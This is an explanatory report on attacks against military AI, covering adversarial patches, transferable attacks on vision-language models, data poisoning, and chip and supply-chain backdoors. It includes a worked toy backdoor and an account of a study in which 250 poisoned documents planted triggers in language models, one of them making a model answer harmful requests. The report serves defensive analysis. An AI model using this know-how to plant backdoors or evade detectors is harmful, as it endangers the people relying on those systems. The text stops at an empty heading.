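The usual objection to this research is that laboratory attackers have advantages an enemy would lack. Du et al. and van Lier et al. both assumed that the attacker had complete knowledge of the detector, including its weights. Du et al. defend this assumption as the worst case for the defender, and as realistic when a military builds on open-source software or the enemy can take apart a captured system.

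An attacker without access to the target model can develop an attack on a substitute. The attack often transfers to some extent, meaning that it also fools the real model, because models trained on similar pictures learn similar features. In *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2024) tested patches on many detectors and found that those computed on larger models transferred better than those computed on smaller ones. An enemy could therefore improve its chances by developing patches on the largest public model it can run.

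The strongest recent evidence that attacks transfer between models comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words and could describe drone footage to an analyst. *GeoThreat* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) attacked several of them without access to their weights. The team took pairs of overhead photographs showing different kinds of land and altered the first of each pair so that a model would describe the second. They computed the changes in 300 small steps, using five public image-reading models as substitutes, and changed no pixel by more than 16/255, twice TNO's limit.

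A language model scored the attack by comparing the attacked model's descriptions of the altered picture and the second photograph. A similarity above 0.5 counted as a success. No unaltered picture scored that high. Altered pictures succeeded in 82 percent of cases on average against three open models, and in more than 70 percent against two models built for overhead images. Against GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, the success rate was 50 percent in one set of pairs and 71 percent in the other. In one example, models described a residential area as a parking lot with cars.

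This weakens the objection that attackers need to know how a model works, since these attackers never saw inside the models they fooled. It also shows that an attacker can insert false content as well as hide things. But the photographs showed civilian land, and the team altered the image files. An enemy would have to get into the video stream or produce the same effect with objects on the ground.

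The objection that attacks depend on conditions is better supported. In a test with a printed patch and a phone camera, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that the detector's average precision recovered from 60 to 85 percent as the distance grew from zero to nine metres. Brighter light also weakened the attack. A larger patch would work from further away, so nine metres is not a general limit, but an enemy rarely knows at what height and angle, or in what light, a drone will arrive. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) criticises earlier work for often ignoring what someone could build and attach to a vehicle. Realistic test data are also scarce. *AutoDetect* (2025), which proposes a way to find malicious patches in military training pictures, calls for military datasets with physical patches and says they are slow and difficult to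 make.

### SABER, a test outside the laboratory

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, accepts much of this objection. In describing its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), it says that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and concludes that the risks to AI systems on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons address hostile interference, but they are hard to apply when testers can't measure the risk.

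SABER is meant to build a model "red team", a group that plays the enemy and attacks a system to find its weaknesses. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the team will attack existing ground vehicles and aircraft in battlefield-like conditions. Programme manager Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian says DARPA wants to learn how an enemy could combine different attacks to cause real harm.

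In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian says that earlier work concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data or the links between the parts. The TNO overlay fits this view, because breaking into the video stream could well be harder than computing the pattern.

The programme lasts 24 months, the first four of which are for planning. Over the next nine, the red team attacks uncrewed ground vehicles in a series of exercises, first to measure how well attackers and defenders do and then to test improved methods. The exercises are repeated with drones in the third stage, and the last stage is for writing up the techniques. DARPA was still accepting proposals in May 2025, so the work should run into 2027. DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results yet, and it may keep the most useful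 ones secret.

Bastian also told SIGNAL Media that the Army needs this kind of testing before it can deploy uncrewed ground vehicles on a large scale. He was speaking as a programme manager making the case for his programme, not stating a formal condition, but his comment connects the fear of deception to the pace of deployment.

No battlefield cases have been confirmed, but some may have gone unrecognised. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a study for the British foreign ministry, warns that it is hard to tell a deliberate attack from an ordinary malfunction. If a drone flies past a tank with an odd pattern on its roof, the drone's owner may never learn whether the pattern was the cause.

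### Training on attacks and removing patches

Adversarial training is the most direct defence. For every batch of training pictures, the software first computes the changes that raise the model's current loss the most. It then trains the model to give the correct label anyway. In symbols, it looks for the weights w that solve

min over w of the average of [ max over |d| ≤ ε of J(x + d, y, w) ]

where d is the attacker's change to the picture x, and y is the correct label. If each attack takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computing as usual. The model also tends to lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures. The main weakness is that the model learns to resist only the kind and strength of change that it practised on. Practice against faint overlays is poor preparation for a poster on a roof. Alhajjar, who recommends the method in the AFCEA article, gives the example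 of a stop sign with stickers on it, which works only if the defenders have thought of stickers.

Another defence finds the patch and masks it before the picture reaches the detector. Researchers can test this on APRICOT, a public set of photographs that each contain a printed patch. APRICOT came out of an earlier DARPA programme, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), which began around 2020 and sought defences that worked against whole classes of attack. GARD's most visible achievement was shared research resources such as APRICOT. It also supported Armory, a platform for testing defences against the same attacks, and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences.

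These tools made it easier to compare defences, but DARPA's assessment at the start of SABER shows that they did not settle how military systems would fare under attack. Strom had complained in 2021 that even DARPA's work with Intel and Georgia Tech on secure AI, part of GARD, aimed to develop new technology rather than to understand its effect on the battlefield.

*PAD* (2024) describes a masking method that needs no examples of patches to learn from. It reports that the method cut the success rate of the APRICOT patches, which are designed to make a detector report objects that don't exist, to 2.27 percent. But in the printed-patch test in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, many other defences outperformed PAD because it often mistook people for patches and masked them. Two of those defences, LGS and NAPGuard, removed the patch effectively. A weapon that masks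 people in its own images could be worse than one with no defence, particularly if it is supposed to hold fire when civilians are near.

### A guarantee, and why it doesn't cover a decoy

The defences above work until someone finds a better attack. Randomised smoothing is different because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. The software makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, and has the model label them all. The most common label wins. Since the noise already shifts the picture in every direction, a small deliberate shift can change the vote only a little. The label is certain to stay the same for any change smaller than the certified radius

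R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is the winning label's share of the vote, and pB is the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two values are about 2.33 and −2.33, so

R = 0.125 × 4.65 ≈ 0.58

The size of a change, for comparison with R, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel. Turning a single grey pixel from black to white gives 1, which exceeds 0.58. The TNO overlay at full strength, on a grey picture of 800 by 800 pixels, has a size of about 25. Certifying a radius of 25 with the same shares of the vote would require a σ of nearly 11, which means noise more than ten times as large as the whole range from black to white, and no model could recognise a tank through that much noise.

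The method is also slow, because the software can only estimate pA from a sample. Establishing with 99.9 percent confidence that pA is at least 0.99 takes nearly 700 noisy copies of a frame, all given the same label. At 30 frames a second, a small drone's computer would have to run the model about 20,000 times every second.

A larger radius wouldn't help against a decoy tank. The guarantee is that the label won't change if the picture changes slightly, not that the label is right. An enemy who puts an inflatable tank in a field has created a new scene, not slightly altered a picture of an empty field, and the model confidently labels it "tank". The noisy copies look like a tank too, so the model gives them all the same label and the software certifies the wrong answer.

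### Checking one sensor against another

Adding a second type of sensor can make decoys easier to detect, because the enemy then has to imitate more than the shape. An unheated inflatable tank lacks the warm engine that an infrared camera would show, and fabric reflects radar differently from steel. Decoy makers can add heaters and metal reflectors, but these make each decoy more expensive.

TNO's results suggest that a second sensor would help against overlays too. When van Lier and colleagues applied a pattern computed for daytime infrared to visible light, it reduced average precision by 29 percent, compared with 75 percent for a pattern made for visible light. A visible-light pattern reduced average precision in daytime infrared by only 7 percent. However, the team did not try to compute a single pattern against both sensors, and an intruder who can reach one video stream may be able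 to reach the other.

The benefit also depends on what the weapon does when its sensors disagree. Suppose an attack fools the camera 80 percent of the time and the infrared sensor 20 percent of the time, independently of each other. If the weapon strikes only when both sensors report an enemy tank, an attack that makes a friendly truck look like a tank succeeds 16 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.2). But an attack that hides a real tank succeeds 84 percent of the time, because fooling either sensor is enough. If the weapon strikes when just one sensor reports a tank, disguising the truck succeeds 84 percent of the time and hiding the tank 16 percent.

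A military that fears hitting its own side more than missing the enemy will require both sensors to agree before a weapon fires, even though the enemy can then hide a tank by fooling only one of them. It could also have an operator check the images on which the sensors disagree, as long as the radio link works.

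## Poisoned data and compromised supply chains

Patches and decoys target a model that its owners trained properly. An enemy with access to the training data, or to a company that supplies the weapon's parts, can instead get the military to install a faulty model or chip.

### How a backdoor passes ordinary tests

A small addition to the earlier toy tank detector shows why a backdoor is hard to find. Besides the sum of its weighted pixels, s, the score now includes one extra input, t, which is 1 if the vehicle carries a small yellow triangle and 0 if it doesn't, with its own weight w:

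score = s + w·t

In standard training, each picture changes w by

change in w = −η·(p − y)·t

Here η is the step size, p is the model's current probability that the picture shows a tank, and y is 1 if the label is "tank" and 0 otherwise. Ordinary pictures have no triangle, so t is 0 and w stays at its starting value of zero.

The attacker adds pictures, labeled "no tank", of tanks that carry the triangle. For these pictures, t = 1 and y = 0, so each one lowers w by η·p. If a tank normally scores +2, the step size is 0.1 and the other weights stay fixed, about 55 such pictures lower w to −3. A tank with the triangle then scores −1, which is below zero, so the detector misses it. A tank without the triangle still scores +2.

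The clean pictures never affect w, so the attacker needs about 55 poisoned pictures whether the training set has a thousand clean ones or a million. Real models, by contrast, have no separate input for a triangle, and the weights that respond to it also respond to other things, so clean pictures can partly undo the poisoning.

Ordinary testing fails to detect the backdoor for the same reason. If the model recognizes the tank in each of 10,000 random pictures of unmarked tanks, testers can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 0.03 percent of such tanks. But this test doesn't measure how often the model misses tanks with triangles, and the enemy can paint a triangle on every tank it owns.

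### 250 documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. Larger models would then be safer, because the same share of a larger dataset is more data to corrupt. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on large language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the AI company Anthropic and two universities.

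The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, or weights, and used proportionally more text for the larger ones. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained three models for every combination, 72 in all.

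The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The team measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text, and the increases at the end of training exceeded 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens (word fragments), or 0.00016 percent. Under the old assumption that an attacker had to poison 0.1 percent of the training data, the attack would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

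The pattern held for a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. It also held in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to its job. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when they came with a trigger and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how often the trigger worked. When the trigger was absent, the model did about as well on standard tests as one with no backdoor.

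Getting 250 documents into the training data may not be hard. Models learn from the public web, and Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text. They also note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whose ranks an enemy might infiltrate, though researchers have studied this route less.

The study doesn't show that such a backdoor would reach a military user, because developers train a model further before release and the team did not test whether the backdoors survive that training. When the team continued training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. The behaviours tested were also simple, and staff would notice at once if a model started producing gibberish. An enemy would gain more from a backdoor that made the model leave one particular unit out of its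 intelligence summaries, but nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for that.

### A poisoned vehicle detector

Weapons that find targets by camera use image detectors rather than language models, and the evidence on poisoning these detectors is weaker. In *AutoDetect*, a TNO team collected 1,456 public pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small colourful square to some of the training pictures and changed their labels to "military truck". After training, they added the square to every test picture and counted how often the detector wrongly reported a military truck.

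The results for YOLOv10, the newer of the two detectors tested, cover nine sizes of square. The F1 score measures overall accuracy and is similar to average precision.

| Share of training pictures poisoned | Attack success | F1 score on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95% |
| 20% | 5–10% | 88–92% |
| 30% | 17–39% | 80–86% |
| 40% | 37–50% | 65–77% |

The attack would be of limited use, because at the poisoning rates where it works fairly often, the detector also gets much worse at its normal job, and testers would notice. The square may not be the cause of the errors, since the detectors often mislabelled clean pictures as trucks at a similar or higher rate. They may have learned from the false labels that many things are trucks. The team concludes that poisoning attacks on detectors are still "underdeveloped".

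The contrast with the language models is smaller in absolute numbers than in percentages. Thirty percent of 1,456 pictures is about 440, which is not far from 250 documents. In a small dataset, a few hundred poisoned examples are a large share and do visible damage. The same few hundred might go unnoticed among a million pictures, but the TNO team did not test whether they would still create a backdoor. Militaries have a reason to use the larger datasets because, according to *AutoDetect*, building a military detector without public datasets or ready-made models is extremely slow and sometimes impossible.

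Many laboratory attacks require the attacker to add faint noise to the picture while the system is running. The team considers this unrealistic against a military, which protects its cameras and data with strict security. They also dismiss poisoning that makes a detector miss a whole class of vehicle without any trigger, because testing would reveal it. They take a visible patch more seriously, since an enemy can print it and attach it to a tank without hacking anything. But their own attack also changes the labels, so someone must first tamper with the dataset. They worry more about a future attack that leaves the labels correct and alters the pictures too subtly for a person to see. Such attacks already exist for models that give a whole picture a single label.

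To defend against this, the team built a tool that screens pictures before training. It uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it. Because the autoencoder was trained on ordinary photographs, it rebuilds odd patches badly. The tool finds the small area with the largest rebuilding error and flags the picture if that error is unusually large.

The standard measure here is the chance that the tool scores a random poisoned picture higher than a random clean one, where guessing would give 50 percent. The tool reached 94 percent on the military pictures and about 97 percent on two large public sets. PAD, the patch-masking method that often mistook people for patches, reached 90 percent on the military pictures but only 63 and 73 percent on the public sets.

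With its usual settings, however, the tool could barely detect squares 10 or 15 pixels wide. The 10-pixel square had the highest success rate in the team's own results for YOLOv10 at 30 percent poisoning, although the team doubts that such small squares matter.

False alarms are another drawback. Half the pictures in the team's detection tests were poisoned, a far higher share than a careful attacker would need. Suppose the tool catches 95 percent of poisoned pictures and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. In a set of 100,000 pictures with 250 poisoned ones, it would flag about 5,200, of which fewer than 240 would be poisoned. A few people could still check those 5,200 by hand, which would be hard to do with all 100,000.

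### Chips, drone parts and pagers

A chip can have a backdoor too. Someone at the design firm or the factory can add a few circuits that do nothing until a particular 64-bit number appears, and then switch off the radio or corrupt a calculation. A tester who tried a billion numbers every second would need nearly 600 years to try them all. Inspectors can take a chip apart and look for the extra circuits, but that destroys it, and they learn only about the chips they sampled. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a weapon failing this way, though the owner could mistake such a failure for an ordinary fault.

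Foreign parts in small drones are a more everyday concern, because Chinese firms make many of the world's drone motors, cameras, radios and flight controllers. Since the end of 2019, US law has barred the Pentagon, with some exceptions, from buying drones that come from China or contain Chinese radios, cameras or flight controllers. A supplier country could tamper with the parts or stop selling them.

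The clearest recent case of a supply-chain attack, which did not involve AI, began on 17 September 2024, when thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded within minutes of each other. Hand-held radios exploded the next day. The blasts killed dozens of people, including children, and injured thousands. Israel had arranged for the group to buy devices with explosives hidden inside. Hezbollah had turned to pagers because it feared that Israel could track mobile phones, and this precaution exposed it to the attack. The pagers had worked normally until they exploded, so ordinary use gave their owners no reason to suspect them.

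The pagers show that a state can plant a hidden function in equipment its enemy trusts and keep it dormant until it chooses to trigger it. That doesn't mean corrupting a targeting model would be as easy. Explosive in a battery works reliably, while the TNO attack's success rate rarely reached even 50%.

### Keeping records of models and data

A military that can't inspect everything can still record what it has installed. The Pentagon's guidance "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September 2026. It requires teams that write software with the help of AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test it, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. This record accompanies the software bill of materials, a list of every component in a program.

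If someone discovers that a dataset was corrupt, the Pentagon can use a record like this to look up which programs depend on it, though the record doesn't detect poisoning itself. Its usefulness depends on how far back it goes, and a team that uses a commercial model may not know what the vendor trained it on. The rule also requires less than a full history of every model in a weapon, since it covers the AI tools that help make software.

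The guidance puts a person in control before the moment of attack. It treats code from an AI tool as "unverified input" and requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to a security-critical or safety-critical function. A reviewer can take days and run tests, while an operator may have only a few seconds to decide on a strike. But nobody can read a model's weights line by line, as a reviewer can read code.

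### A vendor that can say no

Militaries increasingly rent AI models from companies that build them mainly for civilian customers. A company that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it or replace it with a new version overnight. It can't remotely switch off a copy that the military holds, but that copy still has whatever limits the company trained into it. The company could therefore interfere with a military system without being an enemy or hacking it.

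This worry became a legal fight in 2026 between the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The military had used Claude in various operations since 2024, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The department insisted on access for all lawful uses. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports Anthropic's claim that it gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Talks broke down, and in early March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report,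 describes the label as a protection against sabotage by foreign adversaries.

The government argues that a military can't rely on a tool whose maker decides what it may do. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. He argued that because the department's suppliers are largely weapons developers, a model they can't use for their work is a risk to the supply chain. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), an account of the interview on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, quotes him at length. He describes much broader restrictions than the two that Anthropic says remained.

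Anthropic holds that Claude is not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to the California court's summary in *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*. It also argues that Congress wrote the supply-chain law for hostile foreign actors, that Hegseth skipped the required notice and chance to respond, and that he was punishing the company for what it had said about AI safety. The department could have taken the milder step of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, as Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, points out.

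The courts have split over the two designations. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as "unlawful retaliation". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it doing work the department considered necessary and authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that its motives don't matter under this law.

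The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The quotation is from Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a reprint of an American news report.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, though other federal agencies may still use it. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing by the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The question was still open two days later, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018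 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The dispute mixes two concerns, open restrictions and secret changes to a model. If a vendor announces that its model will refuse a task, planners can test for the refusal and buy another model. A secret change would be much more like a backdoor, but there is little public evidence to support that fear. According to Formosa Deportiva, Judge Lin found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model". The Pentagon also kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker. This suggests that it didn't consider them too unsafe to use, though it may have had no replacement ready. Still, testing today's version can't rule out a change in the next one, so the department's concern about control is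 reasonable even if Anthropic never planned such a change.

In this case the government counted a supplier's limit on autonomous weapons as part of the risk, whereas officers normally cite the fear of tampering as a reason to limit autonomy.

### The vendor clause in NSPM-11

While the lawsuits were under way, the government turned the concern into general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and orders an update of the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons. Its clause on vendors requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that "no commercial entity or adversary" can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must also ensure that no one can materially change such a system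 without the government's knowledge and approval.

The clause treats a supplier and an enemy as sources of the same danger. A contract alone can't satisfy it, because a company forbidden to switch off a model would still be able to, and the clause says that nobody may have that capability. Taken literally, the clause would push the military towards running its own copies of the model on its own computers and testing every update before installing it. That would also help against an intruder who broke into the vendor, but not against a backdoor already in the copy.

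A separate section directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against these policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to one year. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq interprets the section as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum doesn't say so as directly, but this interpretation fits the timing.

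The memorandum also criticises earlier administrations for depending on single vendors and calls for using models from several. If one company withdraws or one model turns out to be corrupt, the others may still work. The benefit would be smaller if the vendors all trained on the same public web pages, since the same 250 poisoned documents could then end up in the training data of several models.

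### Poisoning the other side's models

In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposes that the United States secretly poison the military AI of countries such as China and Russia, including in peacetime. This would be done as covert action, which under US law requires a formal presidential finding and notice to Congress. He thinks the best route is an insider, such as an engineer on the enemy's programme, though he calls this the hardest and riskiest option. The poison could build up slowly or stay dormant until a trigger appears.

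Conti is a lawyer making a legal and strategic argument, and he presents no evidence that the technique would work. He says only that poisoning may make misidentification statistically more likely. He warns that enemies could do the same to the United States, which he considers especially exposed because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. If a poisoned weapon killed civilians, its owner might blame the United States, so he wants triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. He also warns that poison in a public dataset could end up in American models.

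One benefit he expects is that an enemy that no longer trusts its targeting software might go back to "less efficient, human-based decision-making". If he is right that this makes the enemy less effective, militaries that keep people in control because they fear poisoning are also giving up some effectiveness. An attacker might even get this benefit without poisoning anything, by leaking a convincing claim that it had. But the loss is worth accepting if the alternative is a weapon that attacks its own side.

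### What an approving person adds

Whether an operator's approval helps against a dormant backdoor depends mostly on what the backdoor does. Suppose the trigger makes the model label a friendly truck as an enemy tank. The operator sees a box marked "tank" around something that looks like a truck and can refuse the strike. The operator is a useful check because they never learned from the poisoned pictures. A second model trained on different data could provide a similar check faster, but many detectors start from the same few public datasets. The operator loses this advantage if they read only the label.

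When a trigger hides an enemy tank from an AI system, or a patch hides a vehicle, the system proposes no action for the operator to refuse. The operator also has nothing to refuse when a chip shuts down the radio or a vendor withdraws a model.

Language models also make the power to refuse a strike less useful. An officer who approves a strike from a drone's video can at least compare the AI's label with the picture. But if the officer works from a written summary of fifty intelligence reports, and a backdoor has made the model leave out the one that mentions a school, the summary still reads normally. To find the gap, the officer would have to go back to the reports, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

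People can also help after a first failure. If an operator refuses a strike on a marked truck and reports it, engineers can look for the marking in the training data and, with good records, find every other weapon that uses the same model. This only works if someone treats the odd label as a possible attack rather than a glitch. Hidden tanks are harder to catch this way, because someone would have to watch the raw video, including the stretches where the software reported nothing.

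## The arguments officers and doctrine writers make for keeping a human in the loop

Officers who write about spoofing, hacking and data poisoning in professional journals often conclude that a person should stay in the loop. Some expect the person to notice a deception. Others want the person to limit the damage, take responsibility for the strike, or keep one flaw from spreading through a fleet. These arguments are separate, and some would apply even without enemy interference.

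It is hard to tell how widely officers share these views. War on the Rocks' *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships* (2022) describes officers as "keenly aware" that any automated system is open to intrusion, and credits two popular novels about future wars for much of that awareness. A few specialists wrote the journal articles in their own names, and the articles offer arguments rather than experiments.

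### Four attacks on a tank detector

Captain Nick Starck, Captain David Bierbrauer and Paul Maxwell of the US Army Cyber Institute describe each attack in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. They look for weak points at each stage in the life cycle of a hypothetical system that learns to identify enemy armoured vehicles.

In their poisoning attack, the enemy guesses that someone is photographing its vehicles in peacetime and paints red stars on them. A model trained on the photographs learns to associate red stars with enemy armour. In wartime, the enemy removes the stars so that the model misses its tanks, and paints stars on civilian vehicles so that the model reports those instead. Unlike the attack that TNO tested, this one needs no access to the dataset, because the enemy alters the vehicles before they are photographed.

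Evasion is simpler. If the model learned from tanks in desert camouflage, the enemy repaints its tanks in woodland colours. To reverse-engineer the model, the enemy sends out different types of vehicle, watches which provoke a response, and builds a copy from the results. An inference attack reveals which pictures the model learned from. If they included classified photographs of the enemy's new weapon, the enemy learns that its secret has leaked.

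The article recommends countering poisoning with rules about where data comes from, technical controls and trained people at every stage. For evasion, it recommends testing the system against known attacks before deployment and keeping a human in the loop "where possible" during operation. For the other two attacks, it recommends keeping strict account of equipment near the front, limiting who can see the system's outputs, and deciding carefully which classified data to train on. It concludes that a human must remain in the loop in any use of AI.

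The article's conclusion is broader than its argument. The article specifically recommends keeping a person in the loop while the system is running only for evasion. An operator who approves strikes can't stop an enemy from working out what was in the training data. An operator might help a little against reverse engineering, because the enemy would be observing a mixture of the model's judgement and the operator's, but the article doesn't mention this. On poisoning, the article concedes that analysts don't have the capacity to check every picture.

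The paper presents data poisoning as an old idea in a new form. Its example is the army that the Allies invented under General Patton before the Normandy landings to mislead the Germans about where to concentrate their defences. But the Allies set out to deceive human analysts, so the example also shows that a human in the loop can be a target of deception.

### Noticing the deception

An operator can notice a deception only by seeing or knowing something the machine doesn't. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jatho and Kroll, 2022), a prize-winning essay in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*, explains why operators could plausibly do this and why they often fail.

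General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, compared an algorithm with a tank gunner. He said a gunner must identify 90 percent of vehicles on flash cards to qualify, and an algorithm could surely do better. The gunner could then decide whether the algorithm was right and pull the trigger, he said. Kroll and Jatho, a Navy commander, object that flash cards measure the wrong skill. A person also judges why something might be a target, and copes with rain on the lens or a picture with pieces missing. A model trained on one kind of distortion can match people on that kind, but the improvement doesn't carry over to others.

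This supports keeping the gunner, but Jatho and Kroll also argue that teams of people and machines are fragile too. In July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after a mix-up that involved no enemy tampering. The ship's combat system had given the airliner a tracking number and then reused that number for a distant fighter jet. When asked about the contact with the old number, an operator correctly answered that it was a descending fighter, and this answer contributed to the decision to fire on the airliner.

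Gunners also get out of practice once a machine identifies targets for them, so they gradually lose the skill they need to catch its mistakes.

Jatho and Kroll also ask what an operator under fire will do if the system scores 98 percent in tests and a trained person scores 88 percent. If the question is yes or no and the two make their errors independently, they will disagree about 14 percent of the time, and the machine will be right in 87 percent of those disagreements. Operators who learn from experience will therefore come to defer to the machine. If an enemy's deception then cuts the machine's accuracy to 50 percent while the operator's stays the same, the operator will be right in 88 percent of the disagreements, but nothing on the screen will show that the odds have changed.

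The claim therefore holds only if the person has good judgement and also knows when to stop trusting a machine that is usually right. The essay's cases are accidents rather than attacks, so they show that such teams can fail but not how often an enemy could make them fail.

Adding sensors might make the operator's task harder. Jatho and Kroll point out that when a system combines more data than a person can take in, the operator has little basis for disagreeing with it.

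They still think a well-designed team can beat either partner alone, and cite chess tournaments in which weak players with computers outperformed both grandmasters and the best programs. Scharre uses the same example but warns that when players had only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person added nothing and sometimes made the result worse. He expected people to need more time to be useful as computers improved, and an operator approving a strike may have less time than those players did.

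### Limiting the damage

The claim that approving each strike limits the damage follows more directly from the threat, because it can hold even if the operator misses the first deception. Defense One adds a reason an intrusion could do more damage as autonomy increases. An intruder who takes over a remotely piloted aircraft has to reproduce its controls to fly it, but with a more autonomous aircraft, the intruder only needs to change the high-level orders, which the aircraft then carries out on its own.

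Scharre calls it "a strange choice" to adopt fully autonomous weapons out of fear of hacking. Removing the radio link might make an intrusion somewhat less likely, but a successful one could have far worse consequences.

His example of a better design is C-RAM, the US system that protects bases from rockets and mortar rounds. Its software marks off the airspace around friendly aircraft and prevents the system from firing into it. An operator then confirms that each target is a rocket or mortar round before the system shoots. The software tracks aircraft more reliably than a person could, and the operator's approval keeps a single error from leading automatically to the next shot.

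Scharre's evidence from combat is more mixed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a Tornado and an F-18, with people in the loop both times. Scharre argues that the crews still kept isolated errors from becoming mass fratricide, because they could halt the system once they realised something was wrong. But a day after the Tornado was lost, another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar. Nobody can know how many aircraft a fully autonomous Patriot would have shot down, and the F-16 incident suggests that the correction came too slowly to fully support his argument.

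In *The Battle with Data*, Whitty (2022), a Marine Corps lieutenant colonel, decides how much human control a task needs by rating the consequences of an error and how far the task involves human matters such as morale and political aims. When both ratings are low, as he judges they are for matching weapons to targets, software can act unless someone vetoes it. Choosing and ranking targets has more serious consequences, so it needs a human in the loop. The commander's decision rates high on both, so AI should only supply information for it.

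Whitty discusses poisoned data and deception at length, but this test does not include vulnerability to attack. He rates analyzing surveillance pictures as less consequential than attacking a target, but notes that the same data can serve both. An enemy looking for the step with the least supervision could therefore corrupt the analysis, and the person who approves the strike might take the resulting error as an established fact.

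The main objection to having a human approve every strike is that it takes time. In December 2025, Shaza Arif wrote in The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence website, that keeping a human in the loop is one of the main ways to reduce the threat. She also warned that commanders benefit from AI only by using its speed, which they may lose by waiting for human approval. An operator who spends 30 seconds on each of forty targets needs 20 minutes, and a mobile launcher could be gone by then.

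The delay from waiting for human approval matters more for some tasks than for others. Scharre thinks it would be small for many weapons, because the operator only has to authorise the target, not steer. But people are too slow to approve each shot against a barrage of incoming missiles. By 2016 at least 30 countries had defensive systems with a mode that fires without waiting for approval while a person watches. Militaries have already given up individual approval where speed mattered most, though mainly for defences that people on the spot can switch off by hand.

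### Bearing responsibility

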